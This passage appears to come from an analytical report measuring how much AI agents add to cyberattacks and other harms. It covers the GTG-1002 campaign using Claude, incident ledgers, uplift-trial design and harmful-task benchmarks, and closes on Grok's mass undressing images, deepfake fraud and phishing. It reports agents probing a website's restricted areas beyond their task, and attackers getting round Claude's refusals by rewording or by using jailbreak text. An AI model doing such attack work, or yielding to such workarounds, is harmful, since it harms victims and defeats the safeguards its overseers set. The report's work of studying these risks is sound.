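Some security researchers thought Anthropic's account implausible. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why models would obey attackers so readily when they often refuse or mislead everyone else. Other researchers in the article compared AI to decades-old hacking toolkits, which are useful but did not make attacks much more severe.

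A more serious complaint was that the report lacked evidence. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, wrote in a public post carried by CyberScoop that it contained no technical traces other defenders could look for. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited the company for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done just as well.

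In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, called the operation "a hybrid model" and argued that existing scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, agreed that the attacks themselves were trivial, but thought the critics had missed the important part, that an AI had largely organised the work.

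The critics quoted in the three articles dispute how much Claude did without help and, above all, how much difference it made. None of them showed that the campaign didn't happen or that Claude wasn't involved.

### Why a share of steps is not a share of uplift

The share of an attack's steps that AI performed doesn't measure uplift, because uplift compares what attackers did with AI to what they could have done without it. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* defines "volume uplift" as the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes with AI, divided by the same product without AI.

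Suppose people would otherwise have done Claude's share of the work by hand, and their time was the only limit on the operation. The same staff could then run five times as many attacks if Claude did 80% of the work, and ten times as many if it did 90%. Klein's estimate that the work would have taken about ten people is close to the top of that range.

But state-backed groups have automated parts of their work for years. If scripts would have done 60% of the work anyway (an invented figure), people would have done the other 40% without Claude, compared with 10 to 20% with it. The same people could then run only two to four times as many attacks. If each of those attacks was half as likely to succeed as one run by people, the group would break into between one and two times as many targets as before. Ars Technica asked whether more traditional methods would have succeeded more often, and we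 can't tell from Anthropic's figures.

A model can also provide a large uplift while doing a small share of the work. If it did 5% of the work, and that 5% was the one step the attackers couldn't do themselves, it would account for all of the uplift.

The most defensible verdict on a state-backed group's attack on about 30 organisations is that agency amplified the harm. If ten skilled people could have done the work, as Klein suggests, a state could have found them, so the harm didn't require agency. With only chat, a person would have had to relay thousands of commands and results, which would probably have been much slower. But if Mitrokotsa is right that scripts could have replaced most of what Claude did, the harm only looked agentic. Anthropic also doesn't say how long the campaign lasted, so the verdict isn't tied to a firm deadline.

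### A ledger of 289 attacks

A larger collection of cases may still have the problems of a single report. *AI Hacking Incidents* is a public ledger of cyberattacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. The cybersecurity writer Daniel Miessler built it to find out how much attackers really use AI (Miessler, 2026, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*).

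As of 17 November 2026, the ledger listed 289 reported attacks. AI assisted a human in 197, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. The ledger groups the semi-autonomous and autonomous cases together as attacks in which AI did attack work. These made up none of the 27 attacks in 2024, 13 of the 80 in 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 in 2026 up to that date (45%).

At least part of this rise is probably real, since agents capable of such work were rare in 2024. The exact percentages are less informative, because the share of attacks in which AI did the work also depends on which crimes the ledger covers. Its early entries include cloned voices and faked video calls as well as attacks on computer networks. The numbers also change as Miessler adds and corrects entries. An announcement published one day after the ledger's date gives 286 attacks in total and 78 of 174 for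 2026. Miessler expects that some cases are missing and others are wrong.

The ledger has three evidence grades:

- "Confirmed" (146 attacks) means that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI, and has evidence such as logs or recovered prompts.
- "Strong" (110) means that a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code.
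- "Suspected" (33) means that AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on an attacker's own claim.

All three grade the evidence that attackers used AI, but not the evidence for how much the AI did. In the GTG-1002 case, for example, Anthropic's logs are strong evidence that the group used Claude, but the figure of 80 to 90% for Claude's share of the work is an estimate. A count of "confirmed" autonomous attacks could therefore include attacks in which only the use of AI was confirmed.

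Of the 289 cases, only 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. Even a long list of articles can depend on a single source. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263*, its record of GTG-1002, links to 34 reports, all of which go back to Anthropic's disclosure. One repeats an early error in Anthropic's summary, "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day. Official sources can be just as dependent. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated the 80 to 90% figure in a letter asking Anthropic to testify, citing Anthropic as the source.

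It is also unclear what the 25 autonomous cases have in common. Earlier in 2026, according to TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report* stated that nobody had yet reported an attack that was autonomous from beginning to end. The difference may come from later attacks or a looser definition. An attack in which a person picks the target and an agent does the rest could count as autonomous in one source but not in the other.

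### What the counts cannot show

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of incidents depends on how much people use AI systems, how often each use does harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report it. In Miessler's ledger, attacks in which AI did the work rose about sixfold between 2025 and 2026. If attackers used agents three times as often and investigators became twice as likely to report that use, the count would rise sixfold even if each use were no more dangerous.

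Their remedy is to ask a question with an explicit denominator, such as what share of intrusion attempts by agents in a given year ended in data theft. Nobody has published the total number of attempts, so the ledger can't show how often such attacks succeed, or whether they succeed more often than attacks by people.

The number of records also doesn't show how large each incident was. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving agents, gives a coordinated campaign one record regardless of how many victims it had. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 records, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Counting records could therefore make a few spectacular intrusions look more important than a very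 common harm from chat.

An incident report is also limited by what its source could see. A provider can see nearly everything its model did for an attacker in its logs, but little of what people did elsewhere, such as building a framework or checking passwords. Estimates based on those logs are therefore likely to overstate the model's share. Providers also see only the misuse they detect, which limits even Anthropic's later study of 832 banned accounts. If attackers run an openly available model on their own computers, no provider has logs, and a security firm has to recognise the AI's involvement from what the attackers leave behind. The ledger lists no model for 170 of its 289 attacks.

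Newsworthy cases are easier to find than routine ones. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms. A phishing email written by a model is hardly news any more, while a first break-in by an agent gets worldwide coverage. Researchers' interests have a similar effect. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products used prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside a demonstration used it. Catalogues also include few successful defences, because people seldom report them.

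Publicity can also influence what appears in incident reports. A company that reports misuse of its model advertises how capable the model is and how well its security team works, although it risks looking careless. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that GTG-1002 had wanted attention, since a state-backed group could have used a private model instead of one that an American company monitors. That is speculation, but attackers may choose their tools for reasons other than effectiveness.

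Other companies have reasons to stay quiet. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, August 2026) covered a testing firm whose evaluations had led models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to compromise real computer systems. The firm declined to say whether any other clients had had the same problem. Databases can't count any further cases until someone discloses them.

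### How two databases label agents

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both cover GTG-1002. Editors curate the database, while the monitor gathers and classifies news articles automatically.

The AI Incident Database's description uses cautious words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly". It also lists Claude Code, the attackers' framework and the open-source security tools as separate systems, which helps a coder distinguish what the model did from what the software did. An entry on tests in October 2026 also distinguishes attempts from results. Agents given an impossible task probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and tried to reach restricted parts of it, but the entry notes Epoch's report that they accessed no confidential information.

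The labels that software adds to the database are less helpful. The software classifies GTG-1002 under "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" and lists a human as the cause and the harm as intentional. Those labels may fairly describe who was responsible, but they don't show that an agent did most of the hands-on work.

OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) labels Claude's task as "Content generation", which would suit a model that only wrote phishing emails. A record from July 2026, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks*, uses "Goal-driven organisation". A search for agents under the second label would miss the first record, which covers the GTG-1002 campaign. That first record also includes articles about political bias in Claude, and one of its AI-generated notes wrongly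 describes the roughly 30 targets as about 30 successful infiltrations.

The label "AI incident" can conceal which steps the AI carried out. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes someone who attacked systems both with an autonomous AI agent and by hand. The autonomous attacks failed because they couldn't get past authentication, but the manual ones led to data theft. OECD still classed the event as an AI incident, on the grounds that the autonomous attacks had directly contributed to harmful operations. Coding the event step by step would attribute the theft to the human and only the failed attempts to the agent, which implies that the hacker would have stolen the data without it.

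## How to measure what agency adds in an uplift study

Readers of an incident report usually have to guess how the attacker would have done without AI, or with only a chat model. Researchers can measure both in an uplift study. They give some people an AI system and others none, set everyone the same task (usually a safe stand-in for the harmful one), and compare the results.

Few uplift studies isolate agency. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 studies, 15 of which were randomised trials comparing people who had a language model with people who did not. That comparison measures the combined effect of the information the model provides and the actions it can take. Suppose 10% of people complete a task with ordinary tools and 40% complete it with an agent. A study comparing only these two groups would show a gain of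 30 percentage points, but not how much of it came from agency. Agency would account for 2 of those points if 38% of people would have completed the task by chatting with the same model, and for 28 if only 12% would have.

### Four arms instead of two

A trial with four groups, called arms, can separate the effect of agency from the effects of the model's answers and the user's own work.

| Arm | What it includes | What the comparison shows |
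|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools only | A person with a search engine and standard software, but no language model | The starting point |
| Chat only | The same, plus a model that can only reply | Against ordinary tools: what the model's answers add |
| Agent directed by a person | The same model in a loop with tools, while the person sets goals and steps in | Against chat only: what agency adds |
| Agent alone | The same agent, with the task description and no help | Against the directed agent: what the person adds |

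The three AI arms need the same version of the model, the same safeguards and the same reference material. Many chat products can now search the web or run code, so researchers have to switch those features off in the chat-only arm. They should still let participants act as human relays, because forbidding this would make the agent's advantage look larger than it is.

The agent-alone arm is cheap because it has no participants, but 80 runs of an agent are not equivalent to 80 people because repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way. It is better to run the agent on many different tasks.

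Researchers also have to decide what to count. In the invented operation with 30 steps, the human relay was more reliable on each target, but the agent got through far more of them. If a trial gave each participant only one target, agency would appear to lower the success rate. To capture the agent's advantage, researchers would have to count successes over the whole period allowed, along with the hours of human work behind them.

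### Choices that can change the result

**Novices or experts.** An agent may help a novice with steps that an expert could do anyway. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups of users. Showing that agency helps novices more than experts takes roughly four times as many participants as showing an average effect of the same size. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, and according to Paskov and colleagues, they often use students or professionals, whose motives differ.

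The word "novice" can mislead too. In Schachner and Wachter (2026), *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, the novice was one of the two authors, who had never hacked but had about six years of experience operating computer systems. Schachner and Wachter compared her performance with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same challenges. A single case like this can show that something is possible, but not how often it would happen.

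A short session favours the agent because a person needs time to relay commands and results. In a longer session, the chat-only arm may catch up. Recording how many people in each arm have finished after an hour, a day and a week would show whether the gap closes before the deadline in the threat model.

A researcher at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who has never used generative AI will probably show little uplift, but might do much better after six months of practice. Training probably matters most in the chat-only arm, where participants have to supply all the context. If they get five minutes of instruction, researchers may attribute to agency a gain that practice would have provided.

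An uplift study with safeguards on measures the product as most people encounter it, while one with safeguards off measures what an attacker could do after bypassing them. A fair test of agency probably needs them off, at least at first. With safeguards on, a model might refuse a request in a chat but carry out the same work in small steps as an agent, so the difference between the chat and agent arms would partly reflect refusals.

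An uplift study that counts only complete successes can miss progress on individual steps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for measuring success at several points, and a later laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found effects on individual steps that a pass-or-fail measure missed. Either measure is better than asking participants how much the AI helped. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a trial in which software developers believed an AI coding tool had cut their working time by 20%, when the tool had increased it by 19%.

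Participants may also ignore the rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, warns that people in a control group can use commercial AI tools outside the test. In a four-arm study, someone in the chat-only arm could open a coding agent at home, which would make agency look less useful than it is. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that they dealt with this by lending participants restricted laptops, monitoring use, or letting people admit to cheating afterwards without penalty.

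### How many people a study needs

Two settings determine the size of a trial. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, usually 80%. If the true completion rates in two arms are p₁ and p₂, each arm needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

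The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Distinguishing a 20% completion rate from a 40% rate requires 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 79 people per arm. Distinguishing 5% from 10% requires 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 432 per arm. The completion rate doubles in both cases, but the second requires more than five times as many people because the difference is five percentage points rather than 20.

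Three of the four arms need human participants, so a full study would need about 237 people in the first case and 1,296 in the second. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number of people per arm to 134 and 733, respectively.

The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants in total. A study with two arms of 55 has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% only if the new rate is about 44% or higher. Splitting the same participants among three arms would make the study even less sensitive.

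#### Rare outcomes

Attempts at many serious harms rarely succeed. Distinguishing a 1% completion rate from a 2% rate would take about 2,300 people per arm, more than almost any uplift study has recruited. Yet if 10,000 people made the attempt, that difference would mean 100 more successes.

Testing the bottleneck directly can reduce the number of participants a study needs. Suppose everyone has a 5% chance of completing all the other steps, and an agent raises success at the bottleneck from 20% to 40%. The chance of completing the whole chain then rises from 1% to 2%. A trial of the whole chain needs about 2,300 people per arm, but a trial that starts everyone at the bottleneck needs only 79 per arm. This works if the agent has no effect on the other steps. A bottleneck trial can also miss part of what agency adds, because an agent may do well by carrying information from one step to the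 next or by going back to fix an earlier mistake. A small trial of the whole chain, with progress recorded at each step, would help check for these effects.

Rare outcomes also make it hard to prove that a harm requires agency. If none of 100 people in the chat-only arm succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%, or about 30 successes among 1,000 people who tried. The analyst would need other evidence, such as a bottleneck that a person relaying messages could not get past in time.

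#### Null results

A study that finds no significant difference hasn't necessarily shown that there is none. Suppose two out of ten people succeed in each of two arms. The measured difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35 percentage points worse to 35 better. If the true rates were 20% and 40%, a trial of that size would detect the difference only about 17% of the time.

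Trials this small have informed decisions about releasing models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person test of whether novices planning biological misuse got more help from Beam, a new model from the developer Reflection, or from an existing model. The report acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant but still concludes that neither model offers material uplift. A sample of 20 can't support that conclusion, and comparing two models shows only which helps more, not whether either helps. Earlier trials were often of similar size. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with 30 experts in three arms and another with eight participants. Neither found evidence of uplift.

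A null result is more useful when it is reported with the range of plausible effects and the smallest effect the study could reliably have detected. For example, "we can rule out an increase of more than 12 points" is much more informative than "we found no significant uplift".

### What capture-the-flag competitions have found

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams look for flaws in systems built for the purpose and prove each success by submitting a hidden piece of text called a flag. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared different levels of human and AI autonomy in an international contest held in 2025. Teams of up to three people had ten days to attempt 16 challenges. They could work with a model and run the tools themselves, build an agent that solved challenges without help, or combine the two. Every team had to submit its conversation logs or a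 record of its agent's actions. The organisers treated a run presented as autonomous as invalid if a person had given the agent hints about the solution.

| Approach | Teams | Mean challenges solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person working with a model | 17 | 2.7 | 1 to 8 |
| Agent alone | 2 | 5.5 | 5 to 6 |
| Combination | 3 | 7.7 | 5 to 9 |

The averages are only weak evidence that agency helped, though they are consistent with it. Teams chose their own approach, and those with more experience may have been more likely to build an agent. Xi and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to autonomy alone. The groups were also tiny, and one team that worked without an agent solved eight challenges, more than either agent-only team. The comparison includes only the 22 of 38 teams that had at least one valid solution. The study had no arm without AI, and it didn't hold the model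 fixed, since teams used models from several companies.

Many people working with a model also made little use of it. Xi and colleagues had another AI model label 48 of the conversations, and it classed 29 as dependent on the AI, with the person mainly asking for an answer or the next step. These averaged fewer than two rounds, compared with about ten when the person and the model reasoned together. Someone who patiently relayed the model's instructions and reported back the results might have closed some of the gap.

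Results by type of challenge suggest where agency might matter. On challenges that involved exploiting flaws in compiled programs, which often takes repeated testing, people working with a model solved 5% on average, agents 20% and combinations 27%. On reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), the figures were 12%, 0% and 44%. But the agent figures come from small samples, with two solutions out of a possible ten on the first type and none out of six on the second.

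A second contest, described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), came closer to holding the model fixed. Tang, Janis and colleagues ran a 24-hour event with 17 new challenges and gave 41 of the 95 contestants an assistant based on three Claude models. They then ran four agent programs with the same three models on the same challenges. The best pairing of program and model scored 4,900 of 7,700 possible points in about four hours of running time, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost less than $100.

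The contestants typically ran the assistant's suggested commands straight away and pasted back the output, with a median delay of 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. Although this resembles what an agent's software does, their results differed from an agent's, which Tang and colleagues attribute largely to poor prompts and missing context. Of the contestants who reported little knowledge of both AI and security contests, 85% solved at most one challenge. Of those who reported knowing little about the contests but a lot about AI, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores.

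This comparison also probably overstates what agency adds, because agents had up to three attempts at each challenge and the second-place score came from the best of 12 combinations. The human arm was not strictly chat-only, since the assistant could use some tools.

The measured benefit of agency also depends on which agent program a study tests. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the four programs solved 12, 11, 7 and 3 of the 17 challenges. A researcher who had tested only the weakest program would have concluded that agency added little.

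Tang and colleagues also tried something close to an agent directed by a person. The developers of the best agent went back to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional help, such as supplying a file it couldn't download. It then solved two of them, which raised its score to 5,700 points, the highest of any team. This shows that a little help can let an agent solve challenges it had failed, but not how much a typical user would add, because the developers already knew where the agent had failed.

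### Randomised studies outside security

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to use either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot, and gave them 50 minutes to build a simple web game. Both tools used the same model, GPT-4.1. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. Prior knowledge of web programming predicted how well students did with the chatbot but not with the agent, so agency may matter most to people with the least skill.

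But the researchers had deliberately weakened the chatbot. It couldn't see the student's code, and its instructions limited it to general help with syntax and examples of at most five lines. These limits suited their main question, whether students understand code that an agent writes for them (they understood it less well), but an attacker with a chat model wouldn't face them. The study therefore gives roughly an upper estimate of what agency added to this task.

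*Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) reports a similar gap. People completed 60% of coding tasks correctly with an agent and 25% with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into a code editor. The two tools differed in more than their autonomy, so the 35-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of agency either.

Researchers can also compare single responses with agents without recruiting anyone. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data science contest in which the organisers scored directly prompted models and autonomous coding agents on the same scale as 29 human teams, who could use any AI tools. This kind of comparison can show what a loop and tools add to a model, but it doesn't test whether a person working with the model might have taken their place.

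### Why harmful-task benchmarks do not measure uplift

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Several benchmarks give agents harmful tasks in a simulated or isolated environment and record how many they complete. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports results from an early one, AgentHarm. GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 48 to 55% of the harmful tasks when no one tried to get round its safeguards, and 73% with a standard piece of text designed to defeat them.

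AgentHazard, whose tasks are made of innocent-looking steps, works in a similar way. Feng and colleagues ran various models in three agent programs and had another AI model judge whether the recorded actions were harmful. Agents did harm in 20% to 90% of the tasks, depending on the model and program, and they did more harm the longer they worked. One model running in the program OpenClaw had done harm in 30% of tasks after the first step and 68% after the third. A test that stopped after the first step would have missed more than half of the cases found by the third.

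These scores combine willingness with ability. An agent that agrees to 90% of harmful tasks and completes 30% of those scores 27%, the same as one that agrees to 30% and completes 90% of those. The first will become more dangerous as its skills improve, while the second is already capable, so its safety depends on refusals that an attacker may bypass. Running the agent on harmless tasks of equal difficulty would help distinguish the two cases, but Li and colleagues found that many benchmarks measure only safety.

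These benchmarks measure willingness and completion, but not uplift, because they don't test what a person could do without the agent. An agent might delete a folder of files in every trial, but anyone with access to the folder could do that with one command. An agent that completes only 5% of its tasks could still provide large uplift if its users couldn't otherwise have completed any. The benchmarks also don't isolate what agency adds. The rise from 30% to 68% shows that harm accumulated over several steps, but a person relaying those steps to a chat model might have reached the same result.

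Safety benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on four agent safety benchmarks and measured how well the four rankings matched, using a statistic that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The result was 0.10, lower than the average of about 0.25 expected from four unrelated rankings. The benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, so perfect agreement was unlikely, but a good score on one is a poor guide to scores on the others.

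Benchmarks are still useful for deciding what to study. If an agent with its safeguards off completes almost no tasks of a given kind, a trial of the agent-alone arm can probably wait. If it completes most of them, the next step is to find out how many people could complete them with chat only.

### How results go out of date

A trial with people can take months, and the model may change in that time. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If participants use different versions, the study no longer measures the effect of one system. Researchers can ask the developer to keep a version available, or run an openly released model themselves.

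The results can also go out of date after publication. In Tang and colleagues' contest, the best agent program scored 1,100 points with the older Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4,900 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. But newer versions don't always help more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's trials with biology experts, measured uplift rose slightly from one model to the next, but evaluators judged the version after that slightly less helpful.

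Better models could widen or narrow the gap between chat and agents. The gap would widen if agents could work reliably for longer. But if a model can give a complete, correct plan in one answer, a person may no longer need an agent to try things and recover from mistakes, and the gap could shrink. People also get better at using AI. An old estimate of what agency adds could therefore be too high or too low.

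If novices completed a task with a chat model in 2025, they can probably still do so, unless defenders have fixed the weakness involved or the model is no longer available. A negative finding may not hold for as long, because novices who failed might succeed with a newer model.

Repeating a whole trial for every new model is rarely practical because each trial needs new participants. The agent-alone arm needs none, so researchers could rerun it with each major release and repeat the human arms when its results change sharply. They would also need to keep the original comparison as a baseline. One researcher warned Paskov and colleagues of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model looks only slightly more helpful than the last but the total increase since the first becomes very large.

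## Harms one response can deliver, even when repeated thousands of times

Some harms are complete as soon as a model produces an output, or as soon as someone reads it or acts on it. A fake nude photograph can humiliate the person it shows even if the model does nothing else. The chat-only arm of an uplift study would capture nearly everything the AI contributes to such a harm, because an agent would have no later steps to take over. The total harm can be very large, since millions of people can make the same request, or one person can make it thousands of times.

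### The Grok images

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter pictures. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests, often to remove clothes from women and children in photographs, and the account posted the results. The New York Times (2026) reported that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts.

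Estimates of how many images were sexualised differ by more than a million. The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. As it explained in *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, it ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated 3 million over 11 days, including images of men and children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of 20,000 random images (65%) as sexualised and applied that share to all 4.6 million images. Its definition included people in swimwear or underwear.

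The researcher Genevieve Oh separately counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The newspaper's minimum works out to about 8,300 an hour, so the two figures are roughly similar.

CCDH's estimate of 23,338 images of children is less certain. It is based on about 101 images in the sample, so sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least 23,000", but the sample doesn't support that number as a minimum.

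CCDH also didn't examine the original photos or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The 3 million images may therefore include some of invented people and some of people who consented. But a smaller sample suggests that abuse was common. The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters of roughly 500 posts collected by a doctoral researcher in Dublin asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors.

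The substitution test is easy to apply to one X user who wants a fake image of one woman within the hour. The user supplies the photo and the request, and the model edits the picture. The model doesn't need to remember earlier requests or keep working after it responds. The account did post the result by itself, but the user could have saved the image and posted it in a few seconds. The harm therefore doesn't require multi-step agency, though it may look as if it does. The total of 3 million doesn't change this, because it came from a great many people making separate requests.

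People can also organise the same abuse without a chatbot that posts. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a board on the forum 4chan where some users request AI-made sexual images and others supply them. Over 41 days, the researchers collected 80,366 posts containing images and videos, or about 2,000 a day. CCDH's estimate for Grok is more than 270,000 sexualised images a day. Grok's convenience probably explains much of the difference, since it worked where people had posted their photos and required no technical skill.

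X limited the feature to paying users on 8–9 January and restricted it further on 14 January, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the separate Grok app still undressed real people. Regulators have moved more slowly. The British regulator Ofcom was still giving updates on its investigation in October (*Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026), and an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect only in early December, Vergnolle reports.

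### A fake colleague on a video call

In January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes, AI-made imitations of senior colleagues' faces and voices. *AI Hacking Incidents* gives the case its highest evidence grade and classifies the AI as having assisted a human.

Somebody had to choose the company, find footage of its managers, get the employee onto the call, ask for the money and move it out of the receiving accounts. AI supplied the faces and voices. The fraudsters could have prepared these in advance or altered their own appearance live, but either way people could decide what the fake managers said. An organised group seeking one large payment can do this work itself, so the harm only looks as if it requires multi-step AI agency.

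A good imitation doesn't guarantee a payment. For the same year, the ledger also lists attempts to impersonate the chief executives of WPP, LastPass, Ferrari and Wiz. The main obstacle to this kind of fraud may be the victim's trust or the company's rules on who can approve a transfer, and an agent would face it too. Holding thousands of such calls at once would take a model to do the talking, but conversation doesn't require an agent.

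### Defamation and dangerous advice

A false accusation does harm when other people read and believe it. Anthropic describes GTG-84005, a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia that it linked to a technology company in Istanbul. The operators used Claude to produce fake intelligence dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. Claude refused some requests, including after identifying one dossier as political defamation, and the operators then negotiated milder wording.

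Writing such a dossier takes one response, or a short conversation if the model refuses at first. The platform also managed about 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site, which could spread the allegations. Managing those accounts required tools and a lot of stored state, such as each account's age and internet address, but ordinary software can supply both. The false accusation would therefore be almost as easy to spread if the model could not act as an agent.

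With dangerous advice, the reader carries out the harmful action, so the model does not need access to tools. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine a child can take, the model gives ten times the safe dose, and the parent follows the advice. The child is harmed because the answer was wrong, the parent trusted it and no one caught the mistake. If an agent had also ordered the medicine, the harm would have been the same.

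### What phishing experiments have measured

A phishing email is only the first step of a theft, but a single model response can be enough to get the recipient to click. Most of the research concerns spear phishing, in which the sender tailors each message to its recipient.

Some recent studies measure impressions rather than clicks. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants knew the messages were simulated and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares how suspicious people found AI-written and real phishing emails. Its researchers considered it ethically problematic to test personalised attacks on their actual targets.

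*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and largest experiment to measure real clicks on personalised phishing. The researchers targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training.

| Type of email | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a security researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
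| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |

Among people who had information about them online, AI personalisation raised the click rate only about 1.5 times. Czybik and colleagues conclude that it nearly triples the rate, but everyone who got a personalised email in their experiment had such information online, while most people who got a generic one did not. About 300 people with such information got the generic AI email, and 5.6% to 7.6% of them clicked, depending on how much information there was. Personalisation made the least difference for people with the most information online, 6.3% of whom clicked when the email was personalised and 5.6% when it was generic.

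The security researcher got many more clicks per email but spent seven minutes on each, so in a 40-hour week that person could write about 340 emails and get about 83 clicks. Each email took the AI 45 seconds on a single graphics processor and cost about three cents, so in the same 40 hours it could write 3,200 emails and get about 320 clicks.

None of this involved an agent. For each address, a program searched the web and downloaded the first five results. One model extracted the relevant facts, another wrote a profile, and a third chose a suitable sender from a prepared list and wrote the email. These steps depended on one another, since the profile shaped the email. But the program ran the same steps in the same order for everyone, no model could extend the search, and one person's click had no effect on the next person's email.

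The AI emails probably lost more clicks through weak writing than through limited research. The security researcher's emails suggest this, because that person also worked from five websites per target. When the models had a lot of information, they tended to paraphrase it and stray from the details that made an email personal. An agent that could look further might still have found better material.

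The click rates come from one university, and a click does not by itself give an attacker a password. The rates could be lower than an attacker would get elsewhere, because staff had received a phishing warning a week earlier and the researchers used only small models they could run themselves. They could also be higher, because the university let the emails past its spam filter, although the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

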